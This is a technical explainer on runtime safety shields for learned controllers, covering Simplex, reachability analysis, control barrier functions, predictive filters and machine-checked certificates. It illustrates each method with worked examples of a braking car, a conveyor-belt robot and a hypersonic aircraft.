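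The usual remedy is a penalty of w(u − u_safe)², where u is the proposed action, u_safe is its projection and w sets the penalty's strength. With w = 1 and u_safe = 0, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.3 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.1, so training again pushes the policy towards the permitted range. With such penalties, building the projection into a deterministic policy matched or beat treating it as part of the plant on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Penalties can also discourage good actions close to the boundary. In a navigation task whose best route passes near obstacles, they slightly reduced one algorithm's performance.

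In an early comparison, Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. No protected policy broke a safety rule, even during training, while the unprotected policies still broke rules after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement by random safe actions earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. Repeated projection tends to keep the plant near the edge of its envelope, where few actions are safe, which leads to more interventions. Penalising interventions improved both methods. The ranking may not apply to a task like the navigation example, because these were small balancing tasks in which the best action is usually safe.

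A learned correction that keeps adapting in flight can also work against a projection. In the drone of Raguse and colleagues, a projection changes the commands to the control surfaces when they would take the drone past 30 degrees of bank or pitch. If the learned correction adapts by comparing the drone's motion with what the original command should have produced, it treats each intervention as an error in the aerodynamic model and counteracts it. In a simulated flight, the correction's estimates grew until they reached their fixed limits. The solution was to subtract the projection's change from the expected motion as well, so that the correction responded only to real modelling errors.

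### Action masks for hypersonic flight

Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, builds a mask for a simulated aircraft flying at more than four times the speed of sound. The policy chooses from 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Hard limits apply to air pressure, structural load, heating and Mach number. Before training, a program divides the possible combinations of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells and picks one representative state in each. It then works as follows:

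1. From each representative state, simulate one step of every action.
2. Delete any action that breaks a hard limit or leads to a deleted cell.
3. Delete any cell that has no actions left.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The repetition removes actions that are harmless for one step but lead to a state where failure is unavoidable, like that of the car two feet from the wall. During training, the program chooses only from the remaining actions. It also considers only permitted next actions when it estimates the value of a step, because a forbidden action with a high value would make the estimate too high. The policy first looks for a safe action close to its previous command, which smooths the flight much as a rate limit would. If there is none, it can choose from the whole permitted set, so the smoothing does not block an emergency reversal.

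The paper shows one simulated recovery. The aircraft starts with its flight-path angle more than 5 degrees from level, returns to within 5 degrees, and settles towards cruise at 35,000 metres and 2,500 metres per second without breaking a hard limit.

Rastgoftar describes safety as guaranteed, but the check covers only one state in each cell. In the one-line unstable plant, for example, a cell from 0.2 to 0.3 is represented by its midpoint, 0.25. An input of −0.5 holds the plant still at that point, so the cell passes the check. But a plant at 0.29 is in the same cell and diverges under every permitted input. The training procedure also includes a reset for runs that break a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee were complete. Rastgoftar leaves model errors and disturbances to future work. The safety check that Krasowski and colleagues used on the quadrotor does allow for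 them, because it accepts an action only if every state it could lead to, under any disturbance in a declared set, is inside the envelope.

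## How does a runtime shield keep an unverified policy safe?

Many of today's shields descend from Simplex, an architecture that engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s to let factories and defence systems replace control software without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why the usual protection made this hard. Critical plants ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority. If operators upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted the upgraded ones and the upgrade had no effect, but if they upgraded a majority, the new version controlled the plant even if it had a bug.

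Simplex instead keeps a simple, trusted controller running beside the new one. It checks whether the plant stays within its safety limits, not whether the two controllers' commands agree, and the new software can reach the plant only through a trusted "safety unit". In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control program and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the audience could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general technique for getting the features of one algorithm while keeping the safety of another.

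This works regardless of who or what wrote the new software. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, replaces that software with a neural network.

### One cycle of the shield

Take the car driving towards a wall. Suppose its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second squared and its engine can speed it up by at most 2. It is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. Stopping takes v²/16, or 25 metres, so the car is inside its safe operating envelope with 5 metres to spare. The shield runs ten times a second:

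1. The policy reads the sensors and proposes an action, which here is full acceleration.
2. The monitor predicts the state one period later. The car will be 27.99 metres from the wall at 20.2 metres per second.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with the envelope. Stopping from 20.2 metres per second takes 25.50 metres, so the predicted state is inside.
4. The shield passes the action to the engine. Had the predicted state been outside, the backup controller would have applied the brakes.

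In the next cycle the policy proposes full acceleration again. This would leave the car 25.96 metres from the wall when it needs 26.01 metres to stop, so the shield rejects the action and brakes for one period. The car never leaves the envelope because the shield checks the predicted result of each action before the car carries it out.

The monitor of Phan and colleagues checks the proposed action in this way. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a monitor that instead checks whether any action the policy could take might carry the robot out of the envelope within two periods, regardless of which action it proposes. The monitor looks two periods ahead because it runs only once per period and the backup controller needs time to act. If the last check found two safe periods ahead, at least one remains when the current check fails, and the backup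 takes over within it. This monitor is more cautious than the first. At 20 metres per second the car would need 5.05 metres to spare, so the monitor would have braked at the start, even if the policy had been about to brake.

### The safety argument and its assumptions

The proof that a shield works is short. It needs three facts:

- The envelope contains no forbidden states.
- From any state in the envelope, one period under the backup controller leads to another state in the envelope.
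- The shield passes an action only if every state it could lead to is in the envelope.

If the plant is in the envelope now, its next state will be too, by the third fact if the shield passes the policy's action and by the second if the shield overrides it. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a plant that starts in the envelope stays there and, by the first fact, never reaches a forbidden state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves the result by this induction.

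The argument never mentions how the policy chose its action. The network could be half-trained, or it could pick actions at random. But the argument does rely on several things about the rest of the system:

- The plant starts inside the envelope.
- The model is right, or wrong only by as much as the proof allows. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a shield that counts on 25 acts far too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical fault can change the plant's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.
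- The shield knows the state. Phan and colleagues assume that it observes the full state, and Desai and colleagues that the estimates are accurate within known bounds. If the speedometer shows 19 metres per second when the car is doing 20, the stopping distance looks 2.4 metres shorter than it is.
- The monitor and the backup controller run on time.
- The backup controller works from every state in the envelope, and nothing else can command the actuators while it is in charge.

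The assumption about timing failed in Desai and colleagues' tests. They simulated 104 hours of drone flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. Backup controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup controller soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. A suitable precaution, which Sha and colleagues had described 23 years earlier, is to give the safety unit a higher priority on the processor than the software it supervises.

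### Why switching near a forbidden state comes too late

The second fact is the hardest to establish because it requires an envelope. Many designers skip the envelope. Their monitor simulates the policy for a short time and switches to the backup only if the simulation reaches a forbidden state.

Miller and colleagues use a plant with three states to show why looking only one step ahead fails. In the first state, the backup controller can keep the plant where it is, but the policy would move it to the second. From the second state, both controllers lead to the third, which is forbidden. A monitor that looks one step ahead allows the policy's move because the second state is not itself forbidden. Looking two steps ahead would work here, but not if the path to the forbidden state were longer.

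The car has the same problem. At 20 metres per second and 24 metres from the wall, it cannot hit the wall within a second even at full acceleration, so a monitor with a one-second lookahead does not intervene. But the car already needs 25 metres to stop. A two-second lookahead is enough at this speed but not at 40 metres per second, where the car needs 100 metres to stop and covers at most 84 in two seconds. Miller and colleagues also found collisions with this kind of monitor in simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader.

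Switching at the edge of the envelope is safe, but a weak backup controller can make the shield needlessly restrictive. In a variation on the three-state plant, the policy would return from the second state to the first, and only the backup controller would go on to the forbidden state. Running the policy forever would be safe, but the shield never allows it because the envelope excludes the second state, from which the backup is unsafe.

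To recover the lost performance, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to switch between two hand-designed controllers, one untrusted and one safe. The network earned a reward for each step under the untrusted controller and paid a penalty for reaching a forbidden state. They prove that the best possible switching rule is safe, provided some safe rule exists, if the penalty is

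r/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. The total discounted reward for a run is at most r/(1 − γ). The factor γⁿ accounts for the discount on a penalty that arrives late. In the longer simulations, with 400 steps and γ = 0.995, the penalty is about 1,485 times the largest reward for one step.

In tests by Miller and colleagues, the trained switch caused no collisions and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the lookahead monitors did. But the proof covers only the best possible rule, which training only approximates. In one scenario, they had to double the network's width before training produced a safe rule. A learned switch also puts an unverified network into the part of the system that the safety argument depends on.

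### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in a traditional Simplex system keeps control permanently once it takes over. That makes sense for a faulty upgrade but not for a policy that makes an occasional mistake. The shield could instead return control as soon as the policy's proposal passes the check. In the example, the car has slowed to 19.4 metres per second after one period of braking, and full acceleration passes the check again. Accelerating leaves only 5 centimetres to spare, so the shield must brake again in the next period and keep braking almost to a standstill. Control has alternated between the policy and the brakes for four periods. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such oscillation at the edge of the safe region can make a system unstable.

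The usual remedy is two boundaries. The backup takes over at the edge of the envelope and returns control only inside a smaller region. Desai and colleagues define that region so that no action can take the plant out of the envelope within two periods, which guarantees the policy at least one period in control. A designer can also require a longer time, such as making the car's policy unable to leave the envelope for half a second. The brakes then stay on for 2.1 seconds, until the speed is down to 3.4 metres per second, after which the policy keeps control for at least half a second.

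Desai and colleagues require the backup controller to reach the smaller region in a finite time. The safety proof doesn't need this condition, but without it the plant might never finish its task. Full braking, for example, never increases the car's distance to spare, because the car travels exactly as far as its stopping distance shrinks. The car had about 2.5 metres to spare when the shield first intervened, so if the rule required 5 metres, the car would stop about 2.5 metres from the wall and stay there with the brakes on.

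A drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly between four points under the untrusted controller alone, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds under the backup controller alone and 14 seconds with the two combined. In a long simulation, the untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

Phan and colleagues propose two other rules for returning control to the policy. The shield can do so once the plant is a set distance from the switching boundary, or it can simulate the policy for several steps and return control if no override would occur. They also retrain the network while the backup controls the plant. At each step the network still proposes an action, a simulation predicts where that action would have led, and training penalises the network if the plant would have left the envelope.

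A shield would keep a network safe whether or not it was trained with a penalty, but the penalty makes the network less dependent on the shield. When Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced each unsafe action with a safe one without penalizing it, the finished networks proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained with penalties proposed none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

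Jin and colleagues make the shield act earlier. It checks whether the policy would remain safe over the next several steps. If not, it simulates the policy and the shield together to find which safe action leads to the most reward. On small grid tasks, even a short lookahead was often enough to find the best route.

### Computing a shield from a rule

The car's envelope came from a formula. If a plant has a finite number of states, a program can compute the envelope and the backup together from a written rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that also handles rules about sequences of events. In its example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve can add 2 litres a second, so opening it could add 6 litres before the controller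 may close it again. The computed shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though a level of 94 litres is itself allowed.

In a smaller case that can be worked by hand, a robot is on a row of five cells, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a hole to the right of cell 5. At each step it can drive two cells left, drive two cells right, or wait. The floor is a conveyor belt that may carry a waiting robot one cell to the right. After every drive, the robot must wait two steps while its motor rests.

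The first step is to turn the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that records as much of the past as the rule requires. This one has three memory states: free, first rest step and second rest step. Driving moves it from free to the first rest step. Waiting once moves it to the second, and waiting again returns it to free. Driving during a rest, or falling into the hole, leads to a failure state.

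The program then combines the automaton with a model of the environment. Five cells and three memory states make 15 combinations. The model treats the belt as an opponent in a game. At each step, the belt may or may not carry the robot, and the model assigns no probability to either outcome.

To solve the game, the program applies the same repeated deletion as Rastgoftar's action mask, removing every combination in which each available action could lead to failure or to a removed combination. What remains is the winning region W, the largest set that satisfies

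W = all non-failed states from which some action leads only to states in W

In the first pass, cell 5 goes for both rest steps, because the robot must wait there and the belt could drop it into the hole. In the second pass, cell 4 goes for the first rest step, because the belt could carry the robot to cell 5 with one rest step still to come. A third pass changes nothing. The shield then permits every action whose possible results all lie in the winning region:

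| Cell | Free | First rest step | Second rest step | Permitted when free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | left, wait, right |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | left, wait |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | left, wait |
| 4 | safe | lost | safe | left, wait |
| 5 | safe | lost | lost | left |

Driving right from cell 2 takes the robot to cell 4, one cell short of the edge. The shield blocks this move because the belt could then carry the robot into the hole during the two rest steps. Whether the robot can still be kept safe in cell 4 depends on what it has just done, so the shield needs the automaton's memory.

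The winning region serves as the envelope, and any permitted action can serve as the backup. Designers therefore don't need to build a separate backup controller, which could shrink the envelope if it were weak. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation.

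Both results depend on the model. If the belt is in fact switched off, the shield still blocks the drive from cell 2. If the belt does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds, because the method counts such cases as won and makes no provision for them. The method also needs a finite list of states. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same equation to continuous plants by dividing the state space into cells. It estimates the moves between cells from samples, so the resulting shields have statistical support but no proof.

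### Shields that allow a small risk

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to failure, however unlikely. Suppose the belt had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying the robot two cells in a step. An opponent who could always choose that outcome would eventually push the robot into the hole from any cell, so the winning region would be empty and the shield could not permit any action.

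The alternative is to cap the probability of failure. This requires a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. An established design, the δ-shield, permits an action at each step if the lowest risk achievable after it is at most, say, twice the lowest risk achievable before it.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that checking each choice separately does not cap the total risk. One of their examples amounts to a three-stage journey. The last stage always carries a 10% chance of failure. Each of the first two offers a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of failure. At each choice, taking the shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so the δ-shield permits it. A policy that takes both shortcuts fails 27.1% of the time, which would exceed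 a 20% limit.

A shield that records the first choice could allow one shortcut and block the other, but memory is not always enough. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is a 50% chance of failure. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side meets the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always fails. When the robot arrives on the left and proposes the fatal action, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action would interfere with a policy that takes it only on the left and so meets the limit, while allowing the fatal action on both sides would let through a policy that always fails.

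Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some plants have no shield that both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves unchanged every policy that already meets it. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields do both, but only for a limit of zero. Wan and colleagues prove an upper limit for any policy, even a hostile one. This does not conflict with Heck and colleagues' result, because it does not guarantee that acceptable policies are left unchanged.

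A designer who wants a firm limit therefore has to decide how to distribute the permitted risk. In the left-right example, the shield could allow the fatal action on the left and never on the right, or allow it with a probability of at most one half on each side. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would break the limit. They prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no general method for computing one.

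One method for building a shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a record of the actions the policy has proposed. For each proposal, it calculates the worst risk any policy could cause if the shield allowed that action after that history, and it adds the action if the risk stays within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the proposals, because actions added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for later ones.

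In one test, a simulated delivery drone followed a policy that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Some policy could avoid all risk here, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the comparison uses a version of the δ-shield that allows a fixed increase in risk instead:

| Shield | Chance of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
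| δ-shield, fixed increase | 24.0% | all |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The new shields did less well with other policies. A cautious policy for the same drone failed only 1.4% of the time without any shield. The δ-shield did not interfere with it, but the shield built from recorded runs blocked about 15% of its actions. When a policy chose actions at random, the shield built from recorded runs allowed no more actions than the shield that blocks all avoidable risk, probably because random runs seldom repeat a history. All the shields were fast enough. Even the slowest handled about 700 decisions a second, and the largest model had 87,000 states.

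A shield built during operation must wait until a run ends before adding newly approved actions. Heck and colleagues prove that adding them immediately can let an unsafe policy through, even though every version of the shield is safe by itself. In the left-right example, once the robot had gone left or right, the shield would approve the fatal action on that side. Each approval is within the limit, but the robot fails whichever way it goes.

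## How is the safe operating envelope computed and proved?

The envelopes in the earlier examples came from a one-line formula or a short list of states. Designers of an aircraft or a robot arm rarely have either. They can compute the envelope numerically, guess a formula and prove it, or have the system search during operation for a plan that ends in a safe state. To illustrate all three methods, consider a car driving at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance d. It can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and brake at up to 6, which is weaker braking than the previous car had. Its shield runs every 0.1 seconds.

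### Invariant sets

Stopping from speed v takes v²/12 metres, so the envelope is

d ≥ v²/12

At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance v²/12 is 33.3 metres. h = d − v²/12 is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. During full braking, d and v²/12 both fall at v metres per second, so h stays constant. Therefore, a car that starts inside the envelope and brakes fully stays inside until it stops.

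A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the plant inside. Any such set can serve as an envelope if it contains no forbidden states, though a small one makes the shield intervene early. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel. The car's envelope is its viability kernel, because even full braking from any state outside it ends in a collision.

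An engineer can test a candidate set by examining only its boundary, a result that goes back to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo in 1942. If every boundary state has an action that moves the plant inwards or along the boundary, the plant never has to leave the set. The familiar advice to stay two seconds away, d ≥ 2v, fails this test above 12 metres per second, because d falls by v metres each second while full braking lowers 2v by only 12. At 30 metres per second, the rule allows a distance of 60 metres, but the car needs 75 to stop.

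The shield also has to allow for the 0.1 seconds between checks. If it permits full acceleration, the car needs room for one cycle of acceleration and for the longer stop that follows. With maximum acceleration A, maximum braking B and cycle time T, the condition is

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

At 20 metres per second, the car covers 2.0 metres during the cycle and then needs 34.3 metres to stop, a total of 36.4. Between 33.3 and 36.4 metres the car is still inside its envelope, but the shield must refuse full acceleration.

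*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for a train that must stop before a given point on the track. A shield's proof needs three facts, and all three hold for the car. Since v²/12 is never negative, d is never negative inside the envelope. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so it always keeps the car inside. Accelerating for longer takes more distance, so a car with enough room to accelerate for 0.1 seconds also has enough room to accelerate for any shorter time.

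Engineers can write these statements in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion, and prove them in the proof assistant KeYmaera X.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the envelope from the plant's equations, so nobody has to guess a formula. It resembles the repeated deletion in the conveyor-belt example, but it gives each state a number, V, instead of labeling it safe or lost. V is the smallest safety margin the plant will ever have, starting from that state, under the best possible control and worst-case disturbances. The envelope consists of all states where V is at least zero.

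*GUARDIAN* (2026), which concerns safety filters for systems with learned perception, gives the calculation in a form equivalent to

Vₖ(x) = min( c(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) )

Here c(x) is the margin in state x, u is the action, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. For the car, c is the distance d. The program starts with V = c everywhere and applies the rule until V converges. Each pass extends the lookahead by one step.

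For a car 30 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second with no disturbance, the value starts at 30. It falls to 13 after 10 passes, which look one second ahead, and to 2 after 20. It turns negative on the 23rd pass and stays at −3.3 from the 34th, which means the car would overshoot by 3.3 metres.

Over all states, the values converge to V = d − v²/12, the same function as h. The method also handles disturbances directly. If a slope or tailwind could accelerate the car by up to 1 metre per second squared, the worst-case effective braking would be 5 metres per second squared, and the envelope would become d ≥ v²/10, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second.

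Apart from numerical error, the result is the largest envelope the model allows. The calculation also finds the best action in every state, which provides a backup controller. During operation the shield only has to look up the value of the predicted next state.

The disadvantage is that the table grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 entries. Four variables require 100 million, and six require a trillion, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry. The 12-variable quadrotor in the closed-loop verification comparison would require 10²⁴. A strict proof must also bound the error between grid points, and Rastgoftar's action mask for hypersonic flight was built without such a bound.

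### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h that is zero or positive inside the envelope and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the tuning constant α, which is a positive number. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·exp(−αt). This bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the plant stays in the envelope.

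For the car, h = d − v²/12. When the car accelerates at u, d changes at the rate −v and v²/12 at the rate vu/6. The condition becomes

−v − vu/6 ≥ −α(d − v²/12)

Rearranging it gives a limit on acceleration:

u ≤ −6 + 6α(d − v²/12)/v

At the edge of the envelope the last term is zero, and the car must brake fully whatever the value of α. Further away, α determines how early the filter acts. At 20 metres per second:

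| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 40 m (m/s²) | Distance needed for full acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 93.3 m |
| 1 | −4 | 63.3 m |
| 2 | −2 | 48.3 m |
| 4.5 | 3 | 40.0 m |

All four settings of α protect the same envelope. A small α makes the car slow down long before it has to, while a large α does not override the policy until the car is close to the envelope's boundary, and then makes it brake hard.

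*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes the standard filter, which projects the policy's proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy the condition. With one actuator, the filter outputs the smaller of the proposed action and the limit. With several, it solves a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), usually fast enough for a control loop. The constraints are linear only if the action enters the plant's equations linearly, as acceleration does here.

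Finding h is harder than using it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a function whose set is invariant under the actuators' real limits. For the car, the obvious choice, h = d, fails because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter can't enforce its condition. The two-second rule, h = d − 2v, does contain the acceleration in its rate of change, but at high speeds it requires more braking than the car can produce.

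A barrier function needs no table, so the number of variables has no fixed limit. In practice, the method works only for systems where someone can find a suitable function and prove that it is valid.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not store the whole envelope. At each check it searches for a plan of N actions that begins with the policy's proposal, avoids the forbidden states, and ends in a small set that the designer already knows to be safe. In symbols, it looks for u₁, …, u_N₋₁ such that

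- u₀ is the proposed action and x₀ is the current state
- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and no xₖ is forbidden
- x_N is in the known safe set

For the car, the known safe set can be the states in which it is stopped before the obstacle. At 20 metres per second and 36.4 metres from the obstacle, the filter can accept full acceleration because the car can accelerate for one period, brake for 34 and still stop about 4 centimetres short. The filter carries out only the first step of this plan, then searches for a new one.

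The guarantee depends on saving the last successful plan. If the next search fails, the shield follows the rest of the saved plan, which is still valid because the car is where the plan predicted. The search therefore has to succeed only once, at the start. A later failure may interrupt the policy unnecessarily, but it doesn't endanger the car.

The plan must be long enough to reach the safe set. With N = 20 periods, the brakes can remove at most 12 metres per second, so the filter would limit the car to that speed even on an empty road. A larger safe set allows shorter plans. If the safe set were the full envelope, d ≥ v²/12, one step would be enough, but the designer would have to find the envelope in advance.

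*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that looking ahead takes more computation and relies on nonlinear optimisation. Still, the optimisation problem grows much more slowly than a grid does. For a plant with 12 state variables and four actuators, a 35-step plan has 560 unknowns, which the filter must solve for before the next command is due.

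Model predictive shielding is a version that needs less computation. It uses the backup controller for every step after the first, so a simulation replaces the search. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes it as switching to the backup whenever the shield cannot certify that the plant could recover from the learned action. For the car, relying on the backup rules out no recoverable states, because full braking is its best plan anyway. But if an aircraft's backup always climbs, this shield rejects states from which only a turn would avoid the hill.

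The three methods compare as follows:

| | Hamilton-Jacobi table | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before operation | Compute V over all states | Find and prove h | Prove a small safe set |
| Work at each check | Look up a value | Solve a small quadratic program | Search for a whole plan |
| Envelope | Largest possible, apart from grid error | Where h ≥ 0, often smaller | States from which the search finds a plan |
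| State variables | Few: six need a trillion entries | No fixed limit, if h can be found | No fixed limit, if the search is fast enough |

None of these guarantees covers a plant that differs from its model by more than the disturbance set allows, such as a car with reduced grip.

### Envelopes proposed by a network

A neural network can replace the Hamilton-Jacobi table. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro et al., 2026) represents V with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For a robot arm with six state variables, that is about 1,300 weights instead of a trillion table entries. But a trained network can be wrong anywhere, so a verifier has to check it over the whole declared range of states. The network uses the opposite sign convention, so V ≤ 0 means safe. For a fixed backup controller, the verifier must prove that no state with V ≤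 0 is forbidden and that one step from any such state leads to another state with V ≤ 0.

Training on violations continues until a search finds no more, and an exact solver then completes the proof, as with the spacecraft certificates of Mandal and colleagues.

An earlier method followed the network's gradient to find violating states one at a time. Clement and colleagues instead use sets of decision trees to mark out whole regions of likely violations, then sample from those regions. This was faster on all five test systems:

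| System | State variables | Total time, earlier method | Total time, new method | Final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.7 min | 1.8 min | 3 s | 97% |
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 97 min | 21 min | 52 s | 95% |
| Model racing car | 4 | over 150 min | 29 min | 9 s | 62% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 139 min | 33 min | 5 s | 45% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 133 min | 29 min | 70 s | 70% |

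The last column shows the share of the backup controller's real safe region that the new certificate covers, estimated by simulating 100,000 random starting states. The states it leaves out make the shield more restrictive but not less safe. For the pole on a cart, the shield would override the policy in more than half of the states from which the backup could still have recovered.

The proof covers a network trained to imitate the plant under the backup controller, not the plant's true dynamics. It also uses a learned model of the rule that defines the forbidden states. The safety theorem assumes that the network matches the plant exactly inside the envelope. Clement and colleagues point out that the shield checks the policy's own actions with the known equations, so the network's errors matter only when the backup acts. They suggest that a margin could absorb those errors, but the certificates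 they report do not include one.

This gap is significant because the backup acts when the plant is about to leave the envelope. In the braking example, if the imitation overestimated the remaining distance by 1 centimetre in each period, the error over a full stop could reach 34 centimetres. The gap could in principle be zero for the model racing car, because a network of this type can exactly represent linear dynamics and linear limits, and the car is the only one of the five systems with both. Even then, the equations assume small steering angles and a corridor of constant width.

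The racing car was tested in five simulated runs with random obstacles and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The unprotected controller crashed in all five and the backup alone crashed in four, while the shielded car never crashed. The shield also applied the brakes if the predicted state was already outside the certified set, a precaution that the theorem doesn't cover.

When no equations for the plant are available, an envelope can be estimated from recorded transitions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) does this by assuming that transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. The guarantee is weaker, because it covers only N steps and allows a probability ε of leaving the set during them. If N is 100 steps of 0.1 seconds and ε is 1%, the guarantee lasts 10 seconds.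 Repeated for ten minutes, it assures only a 55% chance that the plant has stayed inside the set throughout.

Even this requires independent data for each stage of the calculation. The online version by Hashimoto and colleagues reuses data while enlarging the envelope, and they describe it as a practical template that would need further certification.

### Certificates written by an AI system

A language model can propose a formula to use in place of a neural network. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model suggests a barrier or Lyapunov function and, where the plant needs one, a feedback controller. A program then lists the inequalities that would make the certificate valid. Automated solvers get 30 seconds for each inequality sent to them. If they can't settle it, an AI agent tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step.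 The agent may change the proof but not the statement being proved.

One example is a plant with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a cosine in its equations. The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The language model proposed the function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive inside it, and a controller meant to keep the plant inside that circle. Solvers proved that the controller respects its limits and that the circle contains every starting state and excludes the disc. They could not prove that the plant moves inwards everywhere on the circle. The agent's first two Lean proofs of this failed, but the third showed that h rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, which means the plant moves inwards.

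The system proved certificates for 81 of 105 problems in two and a half hours. This required proving 296 inequalities, of which solvers proved 253 and the agent proved 43 in Lean. The system succeeded on 15 of 25 problems that Cao and colleagues added to make the benchmark harder, most of them with five or more state variables. Unlike the neural certificates, these proofs apply to the stated equations, including their sines and cosines.

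Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier methods. By their own standards, these methods had solved 19 of the 51 problems they could handle, but only 11 of the 19 passed when the conditions had to hold exactly. Some of the original checks had left out a small region around the target or accepted a numerical tolerance.

Most of the new proofs still rely on the solvers being correct. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) removes this dependence for reachability analysis. An ordinary tool computes the sets of reachable states and outputs a certificate, which a Lean program then checks. A Lean theorem guarantees that the safety statement is true whenever the program accepts the certificate, so an error in the tool cannot produce a false proof. The published example is an oscillator with two state variables. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*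 (2026) provides a public library for such work, which pairs each kind of certificate with a theorem stating exactly what the certificate implies.

### What the running code still has to get right

A proof that d ≥ v²/12 is invariant assumes continuous motion and exact arithmetic, but the shield runs only ten times a second, rounds its results and sometimes finishes late.

The limit from the barrier function, for example, assumes that the filter can adjust the acceleration at every instant. If α is 20 and the car is 34.9 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second, the formula permits full acceleration. After 0.1 seconds the car is 32.9 metres away and needs 34.3 to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second. With α at 10, the error is only 2 centimetres, but the proof is still invalid. The shield can avoid this by checking the worst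 state at the end of the cycle, as the 36.4-metre condition does. Feng and colleagues' model lets the motion last for any time up to T, so a proof also covers every moment between checks.

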